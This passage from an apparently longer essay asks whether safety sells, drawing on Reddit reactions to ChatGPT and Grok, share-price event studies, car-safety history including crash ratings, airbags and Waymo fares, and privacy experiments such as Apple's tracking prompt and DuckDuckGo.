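*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,154 posts on the largest ChatGPT forum. In the week after GPT-5's release, 27.2% of posts complained about the change, and at least 30.5% of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment. Some posts specifically criticised limits on how emotional the models could be. By OpenAI's count, fewer than 2% of messages to ChatGPT concern companionship or emotional matters. Dai and colleagues take the difference as a sign of how much these uses matter to the people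 involved. It also means a developer listening to its forums would hear disproportionately from attached users.

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 forums and used a language model to judge their tone towards each AI model. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. Users complained about forced upgrades, missing features, GPT-5's performance, usage limits and censorship. Complaints about limits and censorship declined after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November.

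However, refusals were not the main complaint in either study. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' data, mostly because the service was overloaded and people couldn't use it. Users complained separately about its refusal to discuss politically sensitive subjects. Caution evidently didn't put Reddit users off Anthropic, the company best known for it. Anthropic was the only developer whose reputation clearly improved, with positive posts rising from about 20% to 35% between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers attribute the success of its best-received release to the fit between its models and its coding tool.

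Neither study records whether the people who complained cancelled anything. Reddit users are also more technical than most customers, and people who are satisfied with a safeguard rarely post about it.

Replika, an app built around a single AI companion, is a clearer case of users resisting a restriction. In 2023 it removed erotic role-play, and Lai cites research in which users described the change as the death of their companion. The company restored the feature for existing users within weeks.

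Developers' plans show what they expect customers to want. In October 2025 Altman wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental-health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others, and that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. Kantrowitz reported that OpenAI was still planning this "Adult Mode" in February 2026, although some of its staff opposed it. OpenAI had dismissed a policy executive who spoke out against the feature, but said that was not the reason. Kantrowitz expects more pressure to offer such features as AI companies go public.

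The plan still protects children by checking customers' ages, while allowing adults more freedom. But Altman announced looser limits as an improvement two months after the first suicide lawsuit, which suggests he expected relaxing the rules to gain more customers than it lost.

### Governments and advertisers

Governments reacted to Grok's images faster than its users did. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked it by 12 January (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). By 26 January both countries and the Philippines had restored access, after X agreed to safety measures (ContentAsia, 2026, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*). A block of about two weeks costs little in subscriptions, but it risks the loss of every customer in a country at once, which no boycott has come close to causing.

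xAI said in January that it had added measures to stop Grok from making sexualised images of real people. The measures were incomplete. Reuters found in February that Grok's account on X had stopped producing such images but that the separate chatbot still made them when asked. The Irish data protection authority opened an investigation that month. In its prospectus, SpaceX warned investors that inquiries like this one could cost it access to some markets, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). PC Gamer quotes another warning from the prospectus, about "user or advertiser backlash" against Grok's more permissive modes. Companies list every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that SpaceX expected a backlash.

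Sherwood News reports that three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but Grok stayed available and kept climbing the rankings.

Burger King, ESPN and T-Mobile were among the brands that advertised on X in early January, according to Popular Information's *These companies advertised on X as Grok produced sexualized images of kids*. They did so even though advertisers had more to lose from appearing next to Grok's sexualized images than users did from seeing them. Chipotle, which had paused its advertising in 2022 after Musk bought the network, was advertising there again. Leaving had become riskier because Musk had sued companies he accused of conspiring to withhold advertising. The Media Leader's *Inside the Grok CSAM scandal* describes political pressure on brands to keep spending.

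X's advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue from subscriptions to X and Grok rose by $177 million, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The company blamed the drop in advertising on an overhaul of its advertising tools. Even if the Grok scandal caused the entire drop, X gained more from subscribers than it lost from advertisers.

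Institutional buyers may have been warier. The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* reports that few US agencies had adopted Grok despite a government-wide agreement in September 2025. Safety concerns may explain this, but agencies may also have preferred what OpenAI and Anthropic offered.

### What share prices can show

Lost customers, fines, lawsuits and blocked markets all reduce what a company is worth, so its share price should fall when an incident makes them more likely. Economists measure such falls with an event study, a method they have also applied to car recalls. It compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return that the market's movement would have predicted. The usual prediction comes from a regression on earlier data, often about a year of it:

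R_it = α_i + β_i × R_mt + e_it

R_it is the return on company i's shares on day t, R_mt is the return on the whole market, and e_it is the part that the market doesn't explain. β_i measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α_i is its average return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return on the day of the event is then

AR_it = R_it − (α_i + β_i × R_mt)

Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or spread slowly.

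On 8 February 2023 journalists noticed that an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard, Gemini's predecessor, contained a false claim about a space telescope. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% that day, and the S&P 500 index fell 1.1%. If Alphabet's shares usually move 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, and their average return when the market is flat is close to zero, the predicted return was −1.3%. The abnormal return, the difference between the actual and predicted returns, was therefore −6.4%, or roughly $80 billion of Alphabet's market value.

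The loss can't be attributed to the factual error alone, because Microsoft had presented a rival AI search engine the day before and Google's own presentation on the 8th disappointed investors. The error may have mattered mainly because it suggested that Google was behind, which is a judgement about capability. An event study can isolate the unexpected part of a day's return, but it can't divide that part between two pieces of news that arrive together.

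The method doesn't work for Grok, Character.AI or ChatGPT, because none of the companies behind them had publicly traded shares when the incidents became known. For very large public companies, the effect of losing customers may be too small to detect in the share price. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion loses one million subscribers who each paid $20 a month after an incident. Its revenue falls by $240 million a year. If investors value the business at ten times its revenue, the company loses $2.4 billion, or 0.08% of its value.

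Shares like these can easily move by 2% in a day for reasons unrelated to the market, so a single incident has to move the price by about 4% to stand out. Averaging over many incidents reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of their number. With 25 incidents, researchers could detect an average fall of about 0.8%. They would need about 2,500 to detect a fall of 0.08%.

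## Car safety: ratings, brands and driverless taxis

Share prices so far provide little evidence of what safety is worth to AI customers, but the record for cars is much longer. Carmakers have advertised safety since the 1950s, governments have published crash-test results since the late 1970s, and economists have used car prices to estimate what buyers pay to lower their risk of dying.

### Did safety fail to sell in 1956?

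For decades car makers repeated that "safety doesn't sell", usually citing Ford's 1956 range. Every car in that range had stronger door latches, a mirror less likely to shatter and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash. Buyers could add padding for the dashboard and sun visors for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25 (roughly $300 today). According to Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a history written for the US road-safety regulator, no car maker had made safety a major selling point before. Ford spent about a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget promoting safety.

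Chevrolet, the main brand of Ford's rival General Motors (GM), advertised speed and new styling instead and pulled ahead during the winter. By March Ford was running advertisements without the safety theme, and its executives blamed the campaign's end on declining sales. According to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a catalogue entry from The Henry Ford museum, many in the industry drew the lesson that became the slogan.

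The sales figures don't support that lesson. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5% from 1955, but the whole industry's fell 26.6%. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ford had hardly changed its styling that year, so it had reason to expect a worse result. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an enthusiasts' history from Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away.

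A steady market share doesn't prove that safety attracted anybody, though. The optional equipment is better evidence, because buyers paid for it separately. Ford said in a press release that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, compared with 4% for power steering and 6% for tinted glass in their first years. Ronan also gives a lower figure for belts, 11.2%. Power steering presumably cost far more than $25. Ford supplied the safety options at cost, so it earned little directly from their popularity.

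At list prices, adding belts to the padding cost only $9 more, yet most people who bought padding did not buy belts. Ford believed that belts in every vehicle could halve road deaths, but many drivers thought it safer to be thrown clear of a crash, or feared that a belt would trap them in a burning car. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* mentions studies by Ford and another maker, Nash, which showed customers removing belts from their cars. Some buyers who wanted belts may also not have got them, because Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to making about 50 a month.

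Ronan also relays a claim by the safety campaigner Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of collisions put people off driving. The reasons are still in dispute. If Nader was right, Ford came under more pressure from its rivals than from its customers.

Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. That assumes belts would have saved 20,000 lives every year, which would have required nearly everybody to wear one. But only about one Ford buyer in eight had ordered them.

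Buyers who did want seat belts had no good way to choose them. In 1956 the consumer group Consumers Union tested 39 brands, and 26 failed, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets. Buckles broke and stitching tore. The carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, had opposed a proposal for an independent standard.

### What a star means

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. Its engineers drive a new car into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour and measure the forces on dummies in the front seats. In the early 1990s they tested about 37 models a year. The tests inform buyers, while separate legal standards determine whether a car may be sold.

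In 1991 Congress told the agency to make the results better known, and the agency soon began converting them into star ratings. Originally, five stars in the frontal test meant an occupant had at most a 10% chance of serious injury in such a crash, and one star meant at least a 46% chance. The agency later added other tests and changed the formula, so stars now compare a car's risk with an average vehicle's.

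The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, runs its own tests and grades cars from "good" to "poor". In Europe, governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups back Euro NCAP, which published its first results in 1997. It tests cars in frontal and side collisions, and from the start it also measured what happens to a pedestrian the car hits. The single star rating it adopted in 2009 required a minimum score in each area, so a buyer who wanted five stars for her own protection also paid for some protection for pedestrians.

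The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe American frontal crash ratings as comparisons between vehicles of the same class. The test uses a fixed barrier, and hitting one is much like hitting an identical car head-on. Many buyers probably don't realize that a small car with five stars can still fare badly in a collision with a large pickup with three.

Buyers seem to have reacted little to individual crash-test results. When the television programme *Dateline* broadcast IIHS crash tests, neither market shares nor share prices changed measurably. Yet the ratings were informative, because within a market class they closely matched the injury claims insurers received. The programme may have presented the tests badly, or buyers may already have roughly known which cars were safe. A small effect on sales would also be hard to detect, just as a few lost subscriptions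 don't show in a giant company's share price.

### What car prices reveal

Nobody sells "a lower risk of death" as a separate item, so economists infer its price from the prices of whole cars. They collect many models and fit an equation such as

price = a − b × (risk of death) + c × weight + d × engine power + e × comfort

The coefficient b is the extra price of a safer car when the other features in the equation stay the same. Suppose two cars match in weight, power and comfort, but one costs $300 more and lowers its driver's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000 over the car's life. Then 10,000 buyers of the safer car together pay an extra $3 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

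Car buyers pay more for safety. Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990), in *The Valuation of Risks to Life*, made the first estimate from car prices of how much buyers pay per death prevented, about $3.4 million. Car prices in a late-1980s survey of almost 3,000 American households imply between $2.6 million and $3.7 million. Safer cars also cost more in Sweden, but the premium was smaller than what Swedes had said in surveys they would pay.

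The method depends on measuring everything else that buyers like about a car, and safety features tend to come with luxury ones. For example, cars with a driver's airbag were 22 percentage points more likely to have antilock brakes, 10 points more likely to have air conditioning and 94 pounds heavier. A simple comparison of prices would include the value of all these differences in the value of the airbag.

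Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, got around the problem by comparing used cars of the same model built just before and just after airbags became standard, allowing for the cars' ages. Each American model went from having no airbags to having them as standard equipment in a particular year, and a law required them in all new cars by the late 1990s. The comparison removed most of the other differences in equipment, though antilock brakes remained a problem, and many of the estimates control for them separately. As a check, the researchers tested whether a driver's airbag appeared to save the passenger, which it shouldn't, and their estimates showed no such effect once they had included all their controls.

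Driver's airbags prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles. In 1991, when few cars had one, a driver's airbag added an estimated $2,000 to $8,000 to a used car's price, in 2010 dollars. If the car had ten years left, the airbag would lower the driver's risk of dying by about 200 in a million, so even the $2,000 premium implies a value of $10 million per life. In the version of their paper published in 2015, Rohlfs and colleagues estimate a value of between $9 million and $11 million for the median buyer, though they describe this estimate as imprecise.

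The premium then fell by $300 to $1,100 a year, and by the early 2000s it was negative. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute most of the fall to growing supply. While airbags were rare, only the keenest buyers got one, and they set the price. As airbags spread, the price had to fall far enough to attract people who cared less, and finally people who didn't want one at all. In surveys from the time, only 29% of consumers in 1990 and 44% in 1992 said they would pay $500 more for an airbag (about $800 in 2010 dollars), which fits this account.

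The negative prices mean that some buyers would have paid to avoid airbags, probably because they distrusted them. In 1996 and 1997 newspapers reported that airbags could kill small children and endanger short drivers. The reports were accurate, but airbags still saved many more people than they harmed. Buyers' willingness to pay for a safety feature depends on what they believe about it.

Chrysler announced in 1988 that it would fit airbags across its whole range, and it advertised them heavily. Ford and GM held back, saying customers wouldn't cover the cost. Chrysler said regulation was its main reason for fitting them, and within a decade the law had removed any advantage it gained.

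### When every car scores well

Carmakers changed their designs to do better in the tests, even though individual results had little visible effect on sales. Auto Dealer Today reports that IIHS estimates its crash tests have saved society $538 billion. The institute is judging its own work, but it is hard to doubt that the tests helped, since most new cars now do well in tests that many once failed.

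In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a harder test, in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. Only two of the first eleven luxury and near-luxury cars tested earned the top grade, and carmakers soon began strengthening that part of their cars. Once most cars do well, buyers can no longer use the rating to choose between them, and carmakers can't charge extra for a good rating until testers introduce a harder test.

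That makes a small premium hard to interpret. Buyers may not care about safety, or makers may have fixed their cars before buyers had time to leave. In the second case, the threat of losing customers made cars safer, but a study of market shares would find almost no effect.

One of the two cars that passed in 2012 was a Volvo. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, let other car makers use the design, and has built its brand on safety ever since. But it sold only about 763,000 cars in 2024, against about 2.2 million for BMW, which is better known for performance. Ford bought Volvo's car business in 1999 for about $6.5 billion and agreed to sell it in 2010 for $1.8 billion. The financial crisis explains much of that loss, but Volvo's safety reputation didn't prevent it.

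Volvo's prices don't show whether buyers pay more for safety either, because buyers also pay for the seats, the styling and the image of a sensible family. Volvo's reputation for safety seems to have kept the fairly small company distinct for more than sixty years, which has some value. The seat belt gave Volvo little lasting advantage once every car had one, though it has saved an enormous number of lives.

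### After a recall

In a recall, a carmaker tells owners it has found a defect and normally offers a free repair, which limits how much they lose by staying with the brand. Economists have argued since the 1980s over whether shareholders lose more from a recall than the repairs cost.

Toyota's 2010 recalls illustrate why the question is hard. In January it stopped selling eight models in the United States because their accelerator pedals could stick. Its American sales in February were about 9% lower than a year earlier, partly because dealers had fewer cars they were allowed to sell. In March, when Toyota offered interest-free loans, sales were about 40% higher than a year earlier. The whole market was recovering from the recession, so the loans were not the only cause, but many buyers evidently came back for a discount within weeks. The discount measures the lost safety premium better than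 the sales figures do, because Toyota used it to win those sales back.

### Paying for other people's danger

Size is the protection car buyers can judge most easily, but it endangers other people. In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) studied collisions recorded by police in eight states. They found that when two vehicles whose weights differ by 1,000 pounds hit cars of the same weight, the occupants of the car hit by the heavier vehicle are 40–50% more likely to die.

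By one estimate, the total cost to other people is $136 billion a year, equal to a tax of 97 cents on each gallon of petrol. That is more than $500 a year for every vehicle on American roads, and the owners don't pay it.

American cars lost more than 800 pounds on average between 1975 and 1980, as petrol prices rose and fuel-economy rules took effect. By 2005 they had regained all of it, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. Each heavier car gives other drivers a reason to buy a heavier one. If everybody adds 1,000 pounds, they all pay for the extra steel and fuel without gaining an advantage over each other.

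As the theory of public safety predicts, car buyers don't pay to protect strangers. They even pay for extra weight, which puts strangers at risk, because it protects the buyers themselves. Price studies that control for weight to separate safety from size therefore remove part of the safety that buyers were paying for.

### What Waymo's fares show

Waymo, a sister company of Google, sells rides in driverless cars. In June 2026 it provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week in 11 American cities, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). It is one of the few AI products whose price anyone can compare with that of a human alternative, because its fares appear beside those of Uber and Lyft for the same journey.

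The comparisons come from Obi, an app that shows riders the prices of competing services and so benefits when people shop around. For its first study, published in June 2025, Obi collected prices for nearly 90,000 rides in San Francisco. It repeated the study that winter, and Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports average fares of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. Obi (2026) reported that by spring, fares had risen by 18% at Waymo, 5% at Uber and 12% at Lyft. The last row of the table applies those rises to the winter averages.

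| San Francisco fares | Waymo compared with Uber | Waymo compared with Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Published June 2025 | 31% higher | 41% higher |
| Late November 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 13% higher | 27% higher |
| March to mid-April 2026 | about 27% higher | about 34% higher |

Waymo's premium may be smaller than it looks, because Uber and Lyft passengers often tip and the apps normally quote fares without the tip. In the winter figures, an Uber passenger who tipped 15% would have paid $20.09, more than Waymo's $19.69. A Lyft passenger who tipped 15% would have paid $17.79, making Waymo's premium 11% instead of 27%.

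Riders seem willing to pay more for Waymo. In Obi's first survey, 70% of those who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, and 42.7% of all respondents said they would pay extra, up to $10. Few of the reported reasons have to do with accidents. Axios, summarizing the winter study, attributed the willingness to pay to the novelty of riding in a robotaxi. When Obi asked about worries, safety came first, ahead of technical failures and data privacy. Some passengers, then, pay Waymo's higher fare despite doubts about its safety.

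The absence of a driver also makes it harder to tell why passengers choose robotaxis. They may like having nobody to talk to, or may feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. Feeling safer for that reason concerns their own safety, but has nothing to do with how well the software drives. It doesn't seem to be the deciding factor for women, either. In the winter survey, 47% of women would have trusted a robotaxi to collect a child, compared with 57% of men (Obi, 2026).

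A shortage of cars also raises fares. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the area that winter, and a company with more customers than it can serve will charge more, whatever their reasons for riding. When Waymo (2026) launched a paid membership in June, it listed quicker pickups and 10% back on fares first among the benefits.

Tesla's robotaxi rides cost about half as much as Waymo's, so passengers don't pay a premium for every self-driving car. But Tesla's cars still carried a human supervisor in San Francisco, and Tesla was probably subsidising the rides, according to Axios. Molla reports for Sherwood News that Tesla's customers also waited nearly 16 minutes on average, compared with three to six for the other services. Zoox, another driverless service, could also cost more than Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

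Obi could run a much better test in its own app by showing a random half of its users each service's injury crashes per million miles next to the fare, and the other half only the fare. Waymo says its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. If the users who saw the crash figures chose Waymo more often at the same price, the difference would be a safety premium rather than the effect of novelty, tips or the absence of a driver.

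### Conditions that AI lacks

A crash test is the same for every car, and a rival's engineers can repeat it. The car a customer buys is also nearly the same as the one tested months earlier. Graders of AI developers, however, mostly judge policies and published plans, and a developer can change a model after it is tested.

Car accidents are also frequent enough to check crash-test results against real deaths and injuries. Before airbags, about 127 drivers died each year for every million vehicles on the road, and afterwards about 106. With a million cars of each kind, a difference that large would be distinguishable from chance within about four years. Differences in injuries show up much sooner in insurers' data, because injuries are far more common than deaths. Nobody can check an AI developer's precautions against engineered pandemics this way, because the method depends on frequent accidents.

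Finally, a car buyer usually drives the car, so she has a strong reason to read its safety rating. But someone choosing a chatbot is rarely the person a fraudster will target with it.

The conditions for rating ordinary AI errors are much closer to those for cars. Testers can give every assistant the same thousand questions, mistakes are common, and the user often suffers from them. A published accuracy rating might therefore work much as crash ratings did, with assistants improving quickly and the price premium for accuracy soon disappearing. Raters could also follow Euro NCAP's rule and deny the top grade to any assistant that does badly at preventing misuse. Customers who only wanted accurate answers would then pay for some of the protection of strangers.

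## Privacy-branded products

Privacy is more like AI safety than crash protection is. Almost everyone says they care about it, very few people can check what a company does with their data, and many of the products are free. Companies have also sold privacy for long enough that there is a record of how customers responded when one company offered more of it than its rivals.

### The privacy paradox

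The privacy paradox, the mismatch between people's concern for their data and their behaviour, is older than AI assistants. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes an early study in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, yet almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card.

The law professor Daniel Solove rejects the simplest explanation, that people don't care much about privacy, whatever they tell pollsters. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) calls this the "behavior valuation argument". Solove objects elsewhere that the experiments record decisions about one specific risk, while the surveys ask about privacy in general. For example, a woman who gives a bookshop her address hasn't shown that she would let her bank sell her statements. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* (Martin, 2020) found that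 people still expect a company to respect their privacy after they have given it their data.

Others blame ignorance, since few people know what a company will do with their data and so can't tell whether $2 is a good price for it. Cofone tested this against another common explanation, that people know the risk but can't resist an immediate reward. The 357 participants could take a $7 Starbucks voucher and let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or take a $5 voucher and stay off the website. They could also wait a week to learn more about the website before choosing. The test assumes that people will pay to commit early if they fear temptation, and pay to wait if they are unsure of the risk.

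When waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% of participants waited. When choosing early cost a dollar, 10% paid it to lock in the private voucher. Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation, but the difference is between 17 people and 12, which could easily be chance. Cofone also notes that the share who waited rose from 22% to 61% when choosing early cost a dollar. But waiting then paid a dollar more, so anybody who just wanted the larger voucher would have waited too. The most useful figure may be from the group that faced no charge either way, where a quarter took the $5 voucher immediately, giving up $2 to keep a name and a drink off a website.

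A third view is that people are offered poor choices. Solove argues that the work of managing one's own privacy never ends, because every website and app adds to it, and would rather regulate how companies handle data. Some people also refuse to pay for privacy on principle, though they may care a great deal about it. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes a survey by Lorrie Cranor and Aleecia McDonald in which 69% agreed that privacy is a right and that it is wrong to ask people to pay for it. If a firm charged for not collecting data, 61% would call it "extortion".

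### Four experiments with real stakes

Cranor also worked on the experiment most encouraging to companies that sell privacy. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) reported an early version, and a journal published the final one in 2011. Participants in a Pittsburgh laboratory used their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy, each for about $15. The researchers gave them $45 and let them keep what was left.

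A search engine listed real shops. The cheapest had no privacy rating, and the price rose by roughly 25 cents with each step up in privacy. One group saw up to four green boxes rating each shop's privacy policy. Another group saw the same boxes but read that they rated accessibility for people with impaired sight. The rest saw no boxes.

With privacy ratings, 47.4% of battery purchases went to the high-privacy shop, compared with 5.6% without any boxes, according to *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. For the sex toy, the shares were 33.3% and 0%. In the 2007 version, the group with privacy ratings paid 59 cents more on average for the batteries and 62 cents more for the toy, a premium of about 4%. Boxes about accessibility had no significant effect, so participants weren't just attracted to green boxes.

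The researchers had excluded the 12.5% of applicants who were least worried about privacy, and each group had only about 16 people. The experiment also couldn't show whether anyone would pay $5 more, because nobody was offered that choice. The boxes rated what a shop promised in its policy, not whether it kept the promise. Participants paid nearly the same premium for batteries as for a sex toy, which suggests that they followed the rating without thinking much about what each purchase might reveal.

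Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, an early version of a 2012 article, found little willingness to pay for privacy. They invited 225 students in Berlin to buy a DVD from one of two online stores. One store required a date of birth and monthly income. The other was otherwise identical but asked for a year of birth and favourite colour. When the store that asked for income was €1 cheaper, it made 39 of the 42 sales. When the prices were equal, it still made 15 of 32.

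Of all the participants, 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information. At equal prices, all 13 customers of the more intrusive store who gave a clear answer were dissatisfied with its privacy practices, even though the more private store was beside it on the order form. There were only 32 purchases at equal prices, so the true share preferring the private store could plausibly be as high as 70%. The result with the discount is stronger, because nearly everyone who bought a DVD gave up their income details to save €1. One student left the income out, and all the others gave plausible figures.

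In *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) found that shoppers were more likely to choose privacy if they already had it. The researchers offered gift cards to 349 women at a Pittsburgh shopping mall. A $10 card was anonymous, and a $12 card would link the woman's name to her purchases. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other. Among those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, turning down $2 for their data. Among those who started with the $12 card, 9.7% gave up $2 to become anonymous.

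Both groups chose between the same two cards, so they would have made the same choices if people placed a stable value on privacy. People usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the researchers estimated that the ratio between these two amounts was 5.47 for privacy, compared with 2.92 for ordinary goods.

In a second, hypothetical version with 240 people in hospital cafeterias, doubling the difference between the cards from $2 to $4 barely changed people's choices. The researchers found that valuations clustered at the extremes, with many people putting almost no value on the privacy of their purchases and others valuing it at more than $11, so an average would describe very few of them. A company might sell almost as much privacy at $2 as at $1, and earn nearly twice the revenue, but neither price would attract people who put almost no value on it.

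*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2017) reports the largest of the four experiments, in which thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose digital wallets for a gift of Bitcoin. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza, which sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The order in which the wallets appeared also affected students' choices, often against their stated privacy preferences, and reassuring but irrelevant information made them more willing to give up data.

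### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Cost of choosing more privacy | How people met the choice | Share choosing more privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues (batteries) | About 75 cents | No rating | 5.6% |
| Tsai and colleagues (batteries) | About 75 cents | Rating beside each shop | 47.4% |
| Beresford and colleagues | €1 | Different questions on two order forms | 7% |
| Beresford and colleagues | Nothing | Different questions on two order forms | 53% |
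| Acquisti and colleagues | $2 | Started with the identified card | 9.7% |
| Acquisti and colleagues | $2 | Free choice, identified card listed first | 26.7% |
| Acquisti and colleagues | $2 | Free choice, anonymous card listed first | 42.2% |
| Acquisti and colleagues | $2 | Started with the anonymous card | 52.1% |

Price alone can't explain these shares. People gave up $2 for privacy in one setting and wouldn't give up €1 in another.

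Visibility explains part of the difference. The Pittsburgh shoppers saw a simple score beside each price, while the Berlin students had to notice that one form asked for more than the other and work out what that meant. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, makes this comparison and notes that the Pittsburgh result depended on displaying the ratings prominently. But the Berlin students did notice, since those who used the intrusive store complained about it. Besides informing people, a score may make privacy one of the things they compare.

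People's choices also depend on whether they start with privacy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the gift-card result through prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Few people buy privacy when tracking is the default, because privacy is then a gain that costs money, and few accept compensation for tracking when privacy is the default, because tracking is then a loss. The order of the two descriptions may also matter, though the difference between 26.7% and 42.2% was only borderline significant.

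Information helped the Pittsburgh shoppers, but Athey and colleagues found that telling students more about the trade-offs didn't stop them acting against their stated preferences. A rating is useful when people see it as they choose and can read it with almost no effort. Reading a page of explanation is the kind of work that Solove thinks people can't keep up with.

A minority pays in most of these settings. In another laboratory study, reported by Threatpost (2012), 29% of buyers paid extra to avoid giving their mobile number.

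### Apple and the tracking prompt

Apple has made privacy part of its brand. In January 2019 it put up a huge advertisement in Las Vegas that read "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone." Buyers pay a lot for iPhones, but they also get the camera, the software and the blue message bubbles, so iPhone prices don't measure what privacy is worth to them.

A change Apple made in April 2021 is more informative. According to *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026), an app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites must now first show a standard message with two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Apple doesn't let apps reward people who agree or withhold features from people who refuse. Refusing therefore takes one tap and is free.

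In early figures, the share who agreed to tracking was between 11% and 15%, though it has since recovered somewhat. Rijo also cites an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that the share of American users advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. iPhone owners had been able to limit tracking in their settings since 2012, but few had done so. Apple's main change was to make apps get permission before tracking people, who had previously been trackable unless they opted out.

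A refusal shows that someone prefers not to be tracked, but not how strongly, because a person who would pay $20 a month to avoid tracking presses the same button as a person who would pay a cent.

The wording of Apple's prompt may also have influenced users. Apple sells advertising too, and several European competition authorities have described the prompt as a rule that Apple writes, enforces and partly exempts itself from. In August 2026 the German authority made binding Apple's commitments to remove the warning hand and the word "tracking" from the prompt in Germany, according to PPC Land (2026). App publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why advertising pays for their apps. Mendes (2026), in *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt*, reports that developers across the European Union can choose a different prompt. If more users agree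 to tracking in Europe after these changes but the rate stays level in the United States, the difference will show how much of the refusal came from Apple's wording.

Meta, which owns Facebook and depended on tracking, told investors that Apple's tracking prompt would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022. Apple earned a safety premium only if the prompt led people to buy more iPhones or keep them longer, which the consent figures don't measure.

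### DuckDuckGo

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, is a simpler case because privacy is its main selling point. It is free and earns money from advertisements based on the search itself. It grew from about 10 million searches a day in 2015 to more than 100 million in January 2021, then levelled off. In 2025 it had about 2% of American searches and less than 1% worldwide, according to estimates by StatCounter, a web-analytics company. StatCounter may undercount it, since people who choose DuckDuckGo are more likely to block the code StatCounter uses to count visits.

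DuckDuckGo's 2% share may reflect more than indifference to privacy, even though most people could switch to it in a minute for free. They would have to think of switching, and some would expect worse results. Google also pays to be the default search engine. Evidence in an American antitrust case showed that it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mostly to be the default in Apple's browser. Apple therefore earned money from a setting that sent its customers' searches to Google, while another of its default settings protected their privacy.

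DuckDuckGo also offers a chatbot that passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others without revealing who asked. The basic version is free, and a subscription of about $10 a month includes stronger models. The service allows a comparison close to the one that open-weight models allow, because people can use the same model with or without the extra privacy. But the subscription also includes other privacy tools, so its sales alone wouldn't show how much customers will pay for private AI.

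### Signal and WhatsApp

In early January 2021 WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook, told users to accept new terms by 8 February or lose access. Many people wrongly believed that Facebook would start reading their messages. Private messages remained end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the recipient could read them, and the new terms mainly concerned messages to businesses. Elon Musk told his followers to use Signal, a free messaging app run by a non-profit. Sensor Tower estimated that people installed Signal about 7.5 million times between 6 and 10 January, more than 40 times as often as on the same days a week earlier.

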